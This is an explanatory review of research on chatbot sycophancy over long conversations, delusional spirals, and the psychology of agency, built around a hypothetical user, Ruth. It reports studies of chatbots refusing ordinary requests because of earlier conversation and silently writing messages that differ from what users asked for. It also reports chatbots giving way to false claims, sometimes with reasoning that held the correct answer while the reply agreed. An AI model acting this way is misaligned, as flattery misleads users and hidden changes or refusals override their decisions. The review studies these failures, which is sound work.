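
### When the user keeps pressing

Most tests of long conversations start from disagreement and measure how long the chatbot keeps its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the first, SYCON-Bench, which has 500 five-turn conversations with the user's messages written in advance. Some are debates in which the chatbot must defend an assigned position while the user disagrees four times without giving a reason. In the others, the user asks a question that assumes a stereotype or a false claim, then defends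 the assumption with personal experience, claims that others agree, and similar tactics.

Hong and colleagues recorded the turn at which each of 17 models first failed. GPT-4o averaged 4.67 in the debates, 2.92 on false facts and 1.23 on stereotypes, so it could withstand open disagreement for almost the whole conversation yet accept an unstated assumption almost immediately. Larger models held out longer in the debates. The smallest Qwen2.5 model averaged 0.83 and switched sides 2.63 times per conversation, while the largest averaged 4.90 and almost never switched. All the models tested are older ones, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 among the strongest.

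Tang and colleagues extended this design to 25 turns and tested newer models. In their benchmark, a second model plays a user who is confidently wrong, never concedes, and answers each reply with a new argument. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each chatbot had asserted the user's false claim or stereotype as a general truth by turn 5 and by turn 25, out of 100 conversations of each kind.

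| Model | False claim, turn 5 | False claim, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false claims include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the chatbot never gave the correct answer. Even so, a five-turn test would have missed many of the failures. The way the user argues also matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way on false claims by turn 5 in 20 per cent of conversations that used SYCON-Bench's fixed messages, compared with 50 per cent when the simulated user adapted to its replies. Emotional appeals weakened the chatbot's position 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for other tactics.

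When a model gave way to a user's false claim, its written reasoning usually still contained the correct position. Three of the four models show their reasoning, and the correct position appeared there in 50 to 83 per cent of the failures that Tang and colleagues could check. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed and left the correction out.

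These percentages are a poor guide to how often chatbots give way in ordinary use, because few people argue with one for 25 turns about traffic lights. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise the benchmark for this, and SYCON-Bench for not separating giving in from a justified change of mind. In their own simulated conversations, the user sends only five messages. In one, the user believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot should not accept this merely because the user insists, but it should if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. The eight models they tested tended either to drift towards sycophancy or to become cold.

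None of these tests quite matches Ruth's conversation, in which the chatbot agreed from the start and she had no reason to press it. They show how a chatbot gradually gives up a correct position under pressure, but not how far an idea develops once the user and the chatbot have both accepted it.

### When nobody is right or wrong

Ruth's decision about Tom also depends on what she values, such as loyalty or protecting herself. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied conversations like this, where two reasonable values conflict and neither is the correct answer. One conflict was between self-direction (deciding for oneself) and security (staying safe), and the other was between universalism (concern for others) and power (personal advancement). A model played the user for ten turns. The assistants were three open models, Qwen3-14B and two versions of Llama 3.1,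 all much smaller than today's leading chatbots.

The researchers measured which value an assistant favoured at each turn by training a simple statistical tool on texts that earlier projects had labelled by value, then applying it to the model's internal activity. Without pressure from the simulated user, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the user pushed for one value, the assistant generally moved towards it. Pushing for power could reverse the assistant's usual lean, while pushing for security could only weaken it.

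The researchers then steered the assistant towards one value while the user promoted the other. The value that the model favoured by default came out ahead in 39 of 48 comparisons, whether the user or the assistant was promoting it. Early effects often faded. In one case, Qwen's lean towards self-direction fell from 2.10 on the researchers' scale to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, while the user promoted security. So these models follow a user's values, but less so when those values conflict with the model's default. The measuring tool is only moderately accurate, and nobody has checked its results on these conversations against human judgement.

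Conversations also change as they go on, even when nobody is applying pressure. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label what the supporter was doing in 7,515 conversations about personal difficulties. It defined acknowledgement as validation or reassurance that doesn't engage with the details of what the person said. The later the turn, the more likely supporters were to offer emotional acknowledgement rather than ask an exploratory question.

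This is weak evidence that chatbots become more affirming over time. The estimate combines human and AI supporters, and the likelihood of advice rose slightly more than that of acknowledgement. People may ask questions first and respond to the answers later. The AI supporters' odds of acknowledging rather than asking a question were also only about a third of the human supporters' odds.

### When earlier conversation overrides a new request

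An assistant can also let its accumulated picture of a user override their current instruction without the user's permission, which *When History Overrides Intent* (Wei Yang, 2026) calls "relational schema lock-in". Lock-in differs from sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user wants to hear now.

Yang collected public complaints that fit this description. In one complaint, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the requests as procrastination, and refused.

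To test the pattern, Yang had a model play an executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. For ten rounds, the executive discussed the decision with a chatbot, which wrote its own replies. The executive defended the removal in some runs, wavered in others, and came to regret it in still others. Then the executive reversed course without giving a reason and asked for a message to carry out the new decision, such as an offer to take Alex back.

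Five of the six models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 messages. After the ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26, GLM-5 in 34, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Claude rarely refused outright. It usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first, as a thoughtful human assistant might after such an abrupt reversal.

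Changes inside the message are harder to defend, because the user may not see them. Of the 197 messages the models wrote, 71 contained changes the user hadn't requested. DeepSeek altered 29 of its 44, mostly by adding apologies or self-blame. In a second scenario, a founder spent ten turns planning to take a company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies included an email announcing that decision. In 36 others, the model wrote an email that only paused or delayed the plan, and in 45 it withheld the email.

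Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in to persistent users in the study by Tang and colleagues, and the apparent contradiction may come from how the conversations differed. Tang's users pushed in the same direction throughout, whereas Yang's built up one position over many turns and reversed it in a single message. The models may be following the direction of most of the user's messages, so that one new instruction has to outweigh many earlier ones. No experiment has tested this explanation, and it would not account for GPT-5.5, which wrote every message about Alex.

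Yang also studied what people do when an assistant follows their earlier direction instead of their current one. In an investment scenario, a scripted assistant, not a live chatbot, helped 360 participants write a letter supporting a start-up. After a major backer pulled out, all of them chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 participants, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it did not point out the difference. These participants could ask for changes, but 45 sent the suspension letter.

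Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, so their letter contradicted their stated wish. The other 34 said they now preferred suspension. The switched letter cannot explain all of these changes, because 43 per cent of participants who received the letter they asked for also ended up preferring suspension. Participants rated the assistant that switched the letter as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that complied. When the assistant openly challenged the decision or asked permission to comment, only 47 to 61 per cent sent a letter, but all of those letters were cancellations.

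Carrying an earlier instruction forward is sometimes what the user wants. One programmer in Yang's collection had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. When the assistant later refused their request for a complete class (a self-contained unit of code), the programmer was delighted. The programmer had set that rule in advance, whereas Ruth never asked the chatbot to hold on to her suspicion of Tom. Yang tested only history within a single conversation, so it is still unknown whether a saved note about Tom would have the same effect months later.

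## Can repeated agreement mislead a user who reasons well?

In theory, repeated agreement can mislead even a user who updates her beliefs correctly. She can become almost certain of something false if she treats a chatbot's replies as impartial evidence when they are selected to suit her. In mathematical models, most of the danger disappears once she allows for that bias. Experiments with people have had mixed results. In one, an ordinary chatbot made people more confident in answers that were mostly wrong, while in another, a chatbot's advice moved people away from their initial leanings.

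### A loop with two sides

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user mentions a belief and the chatbot confidently validates it. The user grows surer and states the belief more strongly, which makes the chatbot's next reply stronger too. Researchers call this a delusional spiral, meaning growing confidence in a false belief over repeated exchanges.

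Part of this theory concerns human bias. People give more weight to information that fits what they already believe, reason their way towards comforting conclusions, and tend to treat chatbots as if they were people. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be most dangerous for people with mental health conditions, but think it affects others in subtler ways.

To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. In their example, the user starts with a worry much like Ruth's, that their team went to lunch without inviting them. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message. More paranoia in one side's message predicted more in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. But the researchers had told the simulated users how paranoid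 to be and had given some of the chatbots a paranoia-reinforcing style. No human took part, so the result shows that conversations between models can escalate in this way but is only weak evidence about people. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the loop depends on the user's biases, in which case a careful reasoner would be safe. It uses a mathematical model of a user who has no such biases.

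### One round of the model

The user in this model is an "ideal Bayesian". After each reply, she changes her confidence by exactly the amount that probability theory requires, given what she assumes about the chatbot. The question has only two possible answers. For Ruth, these would be that Tom is avoiding her or that he isn't, and we can suppose that he isn't. Each round has four steps:

1. Ruth states a view, picked at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 per cent sure that Tom is avoiding her, she says so in 70 per cent of such rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
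2. The chatbot looks up two facts that bear on the question. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports a fact. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever will most raise her confidence in the view she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. Ruth updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

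The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot only matches what Ruth said in that round, and is not set up to convince her of either answer. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user's confidence in the false answer reaches 99 per cent at any point. They chose this threshold to represent the confidence at which someone might act dangerously, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

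### How confidence builds up

Suppose Ruth assumes that every reply is impartial. A fact suggesting that Tom is avoiding her has a 3/5 chance of turning up if he is and a 2/5 chance if he isn't, so it multiplies her odds by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. A fact pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50 per cent, her odds after n more confirmations than contradictions are:

odds = 1.5ⁿ

Confidence of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. Eleven net confirmations give odds of about 86 to 1, and twelve give about 130 to 1, so she passes the threshold at the twelfth.

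With an impartial chatbot, only 40 per cent of the facts point to the false answer. The chance that they ever outnumber the facts pointing to the truth by twelve is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. With an always-sycophantic chatbot, every reply confirms what Ruth has just said. If she happens to voice her suspicion a few more times than her doubts early on, she becomes more confident in it, voices it more often, and gets more confirmation. She is equally likely to drift the other way, so half of these conversations end in a catastrophic spiral and half in near-certainty about the truth.

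Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at every value above zero, including 0.1. The reason lies in the probability that a reply points to the false answer, where p is Ruth's current confidence in that answer:

0.4(1 − π) + πp

At π = 0.5, this probability exceeds one half when her confidence exceeds 60 per cent. On average, the replies pull her back towards the truth when her confidence is below that level and push her further away when it is above. Without the 100-round limit, the model's rules imply that about 31 per cent of conversations at this rate would end in a catastrophic spiral.

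Invented facts can mislead people even without flattery, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes up its replies at random. If it did so every time, Ruth's confidence in the false answer would drift at random and reach 99 per cent in about 23 per cent of 100-round conversations, less than half the rate for the chatbot that always agrees. In the simulations, the sycophantic chatbot caused significantly more spirals than the random one at every π above zero. Random replies do not depend on what the user has said, so a user's growing confidence in a belief does not lead to more replies supporting it.

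### Truthful chatbots and warned users

One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues modelled a chatbot that reports only true facts but still picks the one that supports the user's view. At least one of the two facts supports the false answer in 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent of rounds. The table shows how often each kind of chatbot would give Ruth a fact that supports the view she has just stated.

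| Ruth's stated view | Impartial | Truthful but selective | Free to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| True | 60% | 84% | 100% |

Truthfulness helps because the chatbot sometimes has no true fact that supports Ruth's view. If every reply is truthful but selective, the facts move Ruth towards the false answer on average only once her confidence in it exceeds about 71 per cent. Under the model's rules, the spiral rate is then about 15 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a chatbot that is free to invent facts. Even so, spirals in the simulations were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 upwards.

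The other remedy is to warn the user. The warned user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often the chatbot picks them that way. She begins by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates π from the replies while working out the answer to her question. If the chatbot invents support every time, she soon learns to ignore it and her belief stays near 50 per cent.

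Warnings reduced spirals far more than truthfulness did. The trade publication PPC Land pointed out that the chart for warned users has an axis that runs only to 1.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for unwarned users. When the chatbot could invent facts, the rate of spirals among warned users was significantly above the impartial baseline only for π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher values, the flattery became easier to detect and the rate fell.

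These low rates have a general mathematical explanation. If someone starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of how her source behaves, the chance that she ever reaches odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a false answer is at most 1 in 99. For the warned user, the same limit applies on average across the sycophancy rates she considered possible. She can still occasionally be misled, so the title's claim that even ideal Bayesians spiral is true of both users, but the large effect depends on the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases still matter at scale, since 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

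When the remedies were combined, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals among warned users than the one that invented facts. Its spiral rate was significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect than invention, and the table supports this. A selective chatbot backs a false view in 64 per cent of rounds and an impartial one backs a true view in 60 per cent, so Ruth would see almost the same rate of agreement whether she was right and the chatbot impartial or she was wrong and the chatbot selective.

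She could tell these cases apart by running her own dual-stance check. If she argued the opposite view, only an impartial chatbot would mostly contradict her. In the model, however, she states the opposite view less often as her confidence grows, so she stops testing the chatbot when she most needs to.

### An experiment with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe the same danger as a sampling problem. A sycophantic source draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user were right, rather than from the world as it is, as an honest source would. The user then treats those examples as evidence about the actual world.

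Suppose Ruth is 30 per cent confident that Tom is avoiding her, and the chatbot's facts have the same 3/5 and 2/5 probabilities as before, but now depend on the view she states. The next fact supports her suspicion with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. A supporting fact would raise her confidence to 39 per cent, and an opposing one would lower it to 22 per cent. Her confidence stays at 30 per cent on average, because the chatbot has told her nothing about Tom. But each user drifts towards certainty. Of 100 users who start where Ruth did, about 30 would eventually be convinced that their friend was avoiding them and about 70 that he wasn't, whatever the truth.

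To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 participants online for a version of a classic psychology task. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and after each of the first two rounds a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. It had different instructions in each of five conditions:

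- **Confirming:** give sequences that fit both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2".
- **Disconfirming:** give sequences that fit the true rule but break the guess, such as 2-8-14.
- **Random:** give sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers.
- **Default:** run the task with no instructions about which sequences to choose.
- **Agreeable:** praise the participant's thinking, again with no instructions about sequences.

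People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident in guesses that were nearly always wrong. Of these participants, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 8.4 per cent of those given confirming sequences, 11.8 per cent of those who used the agreeable chatbot, 14.1 per cent of those given disconfirming sequences and 29.5 per cent of those given random ones. Mean confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with confirming sequences, but fell by 20.6 with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones.

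The evidence that agreement affects users' confidence is stronger than the evidence that it affects whether they find the rule. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the number of people who found the rule did not differ significantly between confirming and disconfirming sequences. Fewer people found it with the default chatbot than with disconfirming sequences, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and its two-sided confidence interval included zero. The gap between the default chatbot and random sequences was much larger and clearly significant, but that comparison was exploratory.

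Batista and Griffiths also argue that the default chatbot behaved like the confirming one, since the two did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. But their test for equivalence in discovery allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate. Drop-out was also uneven, with about 16 per cent of the random-sequence group giving no final confidence rating, compared with about 2 per cent of the confirming group. This is unlikely to explain the main gap in discovery, because even if a fifth of the random-sequence group had left without finding the rule, that group's rate would still be about 24 per cent.

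Random sequences worked better than ones chosen to prove the participant wrong, possibly because a random list rules out many narrow guesses at once. A sequence chosen to disprove "increases by 2", such as 2-8-14, still fits "goes up in equal steps", so a participant could move from one narrow guess to a similar one.

The conditions with set sequences resemble the truthful but selective chatbot in the model, because their examples were correct and only the choice of example differed. But the participants could not propose their own sequences, as people do in the original task, so they could not test a guess independently. The puzzle was also unrelated to their lives.

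### When users expect some flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which found the opposite of what most specialists had expected. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or which public policy to support. Everyone first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided on their own, while others decided after talking to either a chatbot or a version of it that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

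The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot, whereas advice that reinforced their views should have moved them further apart. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted the opposite result. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

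Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, as the warned user in the model does. They still learn from the opposing arguments, which the chatbot includes but raises less often. Consistent with this, the more sycophantic version, which flattered people more than they were used to, brought them less close together, though it did not drive them significantly further apart than having no chatbot did. People who used AI at least weekly also moved closer together than less frequent users did.

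Conlon and Schwardmann's result is good evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice usually makes people more extreme. It is weaker evidence against spirals, because each conversation concerned a single decision and the study measured averages. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, when a truthful but selective chatbot talks to unwarned users, about 85 per cent of them move towards the truth and 15 per cent spiral. Conlon and Schwardmann's method would record that users' beliefs became more accurate on average, which cannot rule out a badly misled minority.

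### How far the model's assumptions hold

The model's user starts with 50 per cent confidence in the false answer, which fits a suspicion like Ruth's better than the outlandish beliefs that prompted the research. A user who started at 1 per cent would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99 per cent. She would also state the true answer in nearly every early round, and the chatbot would agree with it, so in this model she would practically never spiral. A real user might reach a strange belief through a series of smaller ones, each plausible given the last, but the model cannot represent this because it has only one question with two possible answers.

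Having only two possible answers also makes the user's task easier, because evidence against one is evidence for the other. But Ruth has several possibilities to consider, including that Tom is overworked or looking after his mother. A chatbot that never mentions these can mislead her without saying anything against them. The number puzzle also had many possible answers, and most people never thought of the true rule.

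The chatbot in the model also has new facts to offer in every round, whereas Ruth's could do little more than rephrase her suspicion. A careful reasoner would count a point only once, however often it was rephrased. If she notices the repetition, a dozen agreeable replies should persuade her much less than a dozen facts would.

The right value for π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues use the SycEval benchmark to estimate it at roughly 50 to 70 per cent for leading chatbots. But Batista and Griffiths report that the models in that benchmark switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. If π were that low, the replies would favour the truth on average at every level of confidence, and spirals would happen only through a run of bad luck.

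### What outside evidence can reverse

Ruth could also ask a mutual friend, or Tom himself. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model a user who receives outside evidence while the loop with the chatbot continues. For a user with no prior leaning, and without random fluctuations, their equation becomes:

dH/dt = aH − 2r·sinh(H) − kμ

H is the logarithm of the user's odds in favour of the false belief, so it is zero at 50 per cent confidence and positive above that. The left side is how fast H changes. The strength of the feedback is a, which Ghosh and colleagues calculate by multiplying how strongly the chatbot echoes the user by how much flattery sways the user, so there is no feedback if either is zero. The second term, with strength r, is the user's own tendency to return to doubt, which grows steeply as her belief becomes extreme. In the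 last term, μ is the authenticity of the outside evidence and k is the weight the user gives it.

Without outside evidence, the outcome depends on whether a is greater than 2r. If a is smaller, doubt returns the user's confidence in the false belief to 50 per cent. If a is larger, the system is bistable, meaning that her confidence moves away from 50 per cent and settles at one of two stable levels, one above and one below. With r = 0.5, for example, her confidence settles at 74 or 26 per cent when feedback is a = 1.2, and at 90 or 10 per cent when a = 2.

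Weak evidence barely moves someone who has settled into the false belief. At a = 2, evidence with kμ = 0.5 lowers her confidence in it only from 90 to 87 per cent, however long the evidence continues. Once kμ exceeds about 0.90, the false belief is no longer stable and she moves to the true one. She then keeps the true belief even if the evidence stops, because the chatbot now echoes it. So a vague remark that Tom has been busy might barely change Ruth's belief, whereas hearing from Tom that his mother is ill could correct it.

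The evidence needed rises quickly with the loop's strength, from about 0.33 at a = 1.5 to about 2.5 at a = 3. It also has to come from sources the chatbot didn't select. If the chatbot picks true sources that match the user's belief, the evidence term changes sign and adds to a, so reading the sources strengthens the loop.

These results are purely theoretical, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the quantities in people. The model also cannot be used to test whether warnings work, because Ghosh and colleagues define an informed user as one who is hardly swayed by flattery, which assumes the loop away.

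Friends don't necessarily help, since they may share the false belief. A follow-up paper, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), simulated a network of 1,000 people influenced by both their chatbots and their neighbours. Left to itself, the group kept the false belief. It gave it up when a small share of the best-connected people learned the truth and held to it. But the researchers assumed that nobody could sway these informed people, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice. A real user may also take a friend's objection back to the chatbot, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence.

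### A chatbot that changes along with the user

Chandra and colleagues keep π fixed throughout a conversation and don't model how the chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this influence in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how strongly each side's earlier messages predicted the later ones.

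A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The user's delusional messages strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but this effect lost half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. On average, its own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, while the user's earlier messages raised those odds by only about a quarter.

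This supports the two-way loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed, but suggests that agreement with the user is only part of what sustains it. A chatbot that stopped echoing its user could still continue a delusion from its own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

The study cannot establish cause and effect, since nobody varied the chatbots' behaviour. Some of the same pattern could also appear in any conversation that stayed on one subject. Most participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so their messages show how a spiral may sustain itself once it has begun, but not how likely an ordinary user is to enter one.

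## What do people feel they control when a computer acts on their words?

When people choose a result and tell a computer to produce it, they tend to judge that they caused it, but an indirect test of their immediate feeling finds no sense of having done so. The experiments behind this finding used key presses and simple animations, not a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Older experiments found that people can feel some control over movements they did not make, and none over movements they did. Ruth could therefore be wrong in either direction about who led her conversation about Tom.

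### Measuring the judgement and the feeling

To measure the judgement of agency, researchers ask people after an event how much they caused or controlled it, usually on a rating scale. This method is simple, but Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, points out that "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it. People may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants. The question can't easily capture the feeling of agency, because people have to reflect to answer it and the feeling comes before reflection.

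Researchers usually measure the sense of agency through people's perception of time. In the original experiment, which Haggard's team published in 2002, participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key that triggered a tone 250 milliseconds later. They then judged where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. They placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than when either happened alone, so the gap between them seemed shorter than it was. This effect is called intentional binding because it was absent when the movement was passive.

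In *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, Coyle (2013) reports typical figures from an experiment in which nineteen people pressed a key and heard a beep 250 milliseconds later. The interval seemed to last 207 milliseconds on average, a binding effect of 43 milliseconds. When they tapped their own arm instead, it seemed to last only 141 milliseconds, which Coyle interprets as a greater sense of control.

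In a quicker version of the test, participants estimate the interval in milliseconds. These estimates need a baseline, because people misjudge short intervals anyway. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, put 26 people in a virtual room where they either pressed a button or saw it go down by itself, then estimated the time until a tone. The real intervals averaged 467 milliseconds, but the estimates averaged 271 after a person's own press and 308 after the button moved by itself. Only the 37-millisecond difference between the two estimates counts as binding. The rest of the underestimate comes from a general tendency to judge the intervals as shorter than they are.

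### What binding may really measure

Researchers disagree about whether binding depends on intention. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) found the same amount of binding when people pressed a virtual button and when they only watched a virtual hand press it. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane et al., 2024) found that intervals seemed no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one. The 2024 paper attributes binding to prediction and to how the brain combines sensory signals.

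Wiesing and Zimmermann tried to repeat Suzuki's experiment and got the opposite result. Estimates averaged 335 milliseconds when participants watched the virtual hand, compared with 271 when they pressed the button themselves. A later attempt at a direct replication also failed to reproduce the original findings.

The broadest evidence comes from *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, including Haggard, 2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies. Binding was stronger for more voluntary actions, but the shift in the perceived time of the outcome also depended on how long the outcome took to arrive, whether it was pleasant, and which sense detected it. Binding therefore probably reflects intention in part, but two situations can differ in binding without differing in the feeling of agency.

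Binding is also a poor guide to how much control people would report. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) found no significant correlation between people's binding scores and their answers to a questionnaire on their sense of agency, either among patients or in the comparison group. This could mean either that the feeling and the judgement are separate, as the theory holds, or that binding is a poor measure of the feeling.

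### Where the experience comes from

The most influential explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model, which is based on how the brain controls movement. When you decide to move your arm, your brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict what you will see and feel. If the prediction matches what happens, you experience the movement as yours, but if it doesn't, you may feel that something else moved your arm.

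Haggard accepts that prediction matters but identifies two gaps in this model. First, when a result matches the prediction perfectly, there is no difference between them, so it is unclear how the match could produce a positive experience of having done something. Second, the model leaves out people's ability to work out afterwards that they must have caused an event. In an experiment by Moore and Haggard, a key press produced a tone with either high or low probability. When the probability was high, participants perceived the press as later even on trials with no tone, which points to prediction. When it was low, they did so only if the tone sounded, which points to inference afterwards. Moore therefore suggests that people combine several kinds of evidence about their own agency and give the most weight to the most reliable.

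Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) raise a newer challenge in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*. They had people aim at areas on a screen and then altered what they saw of the result. Participants' sense of agency depended on whether the result matched their goal, not on whether their movement was a suitable way to reach it. If the same holds for conversation, a reply that gives users what they were hoping for might feel like their own achievement even if they contributed little to it. That would give sycophantic replies an advantage, but aiming at a target is very different from asking for advice.

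The psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation puts less weight on movement. It holds that we never observe our thoughts causing our actions. We infer that a thought caused an action when the thought came just before the action (priority) and matched it (consistency), and the action had no other obvious cause (exclusivity). Wegner thought this inference was mistaken, because unconscious processes are the real causes of our actions. The theory also predicts that people can feel some control over a movement they did not make if a matching thought comes just before it.

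### Hands that belong to someone else

In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman tested this by making another person's arms look like the participant's own. The participant wore a smock and faced a mirror with their own arms hidden at their sides. A helper stood behind them, out of sight, and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's gloved hands appeared where the participant's would have been. The helper followed instructions heard over headphones, such as to wave hello with the right hand.

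Some participants heard the same instructions, so they knew what each movement would be, while the others heard nothing. None of them had any control over the hands, but on a scale from 1 to 7, the 16 participants who heard the instructions rated their control at 3.00 on average, and the 17 who heard nothing rated it at 2.05.

Two larger experiments tested whether the preview was responsible. In one, with 137 participants, the average rating was 2.46 when the instructions matched the movement and 1.77 when they described the wrong movement, which was about the same as when participants heard no instructions. In the other, the average was 2.55 when participants heard each instruction three seconds before the helper moved, and 1.71 when they heard it three seconds after. Ratings were higher only when the thought matched the movement and came before it, as Wegner's theory requires.

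The illusion was weak, since every average rating of control was below the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, hearing the instructions did not significantly change how much the arms looked or felt like the participant's own. The illusion still seems to be real, because when the helper snapped a rubber band against their own wrist after the movements, participants who had heard matching instructions showed a clear skin response, while the others had largely stopped reacting. *Ageing and agency* reports a later, similar experiment in which younger adults rated their control at 3.36 when the instruction matched the movement and 1.39 when it didn't. The effect was smaller in older adults.

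Ruth's conversation met two of Wegner's three conditions. She suspected that Tom was avoiding her before she read the reply, and the reply matched her suspicion. It did not meet the third, because the chatbot was an obvious rival author of the words. On Wegner's theory, she should feel little authorship of the reply, which fits her mistaking it for a second opinion.

### The Ouija board

The ideomotor effect is closer to Ruth's mistake. The nineteenth-century physiologist William Carpenter used the term "ideo-motor action" for movements that people make because they expect something to happen, without being aware of intending to move. *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* (2025) gives the example of the Chevreul pendulum, a weight on a string. People who expect the weight to swing make tiny movements that set it swinging, even when told to hold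 it still.

A Ouija board works the same way. The players rest their fingers on a small wheeled pointer, which moves across a board of letters and spells out messages. *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* explains that the wheels amplify small movements of the players' hands. Because the players never consciously intended those movements, they have no sense of agency over the result and often credit it to a spirit. When several people touch the pointer, it is also harder for any of them to tell who is pushing.

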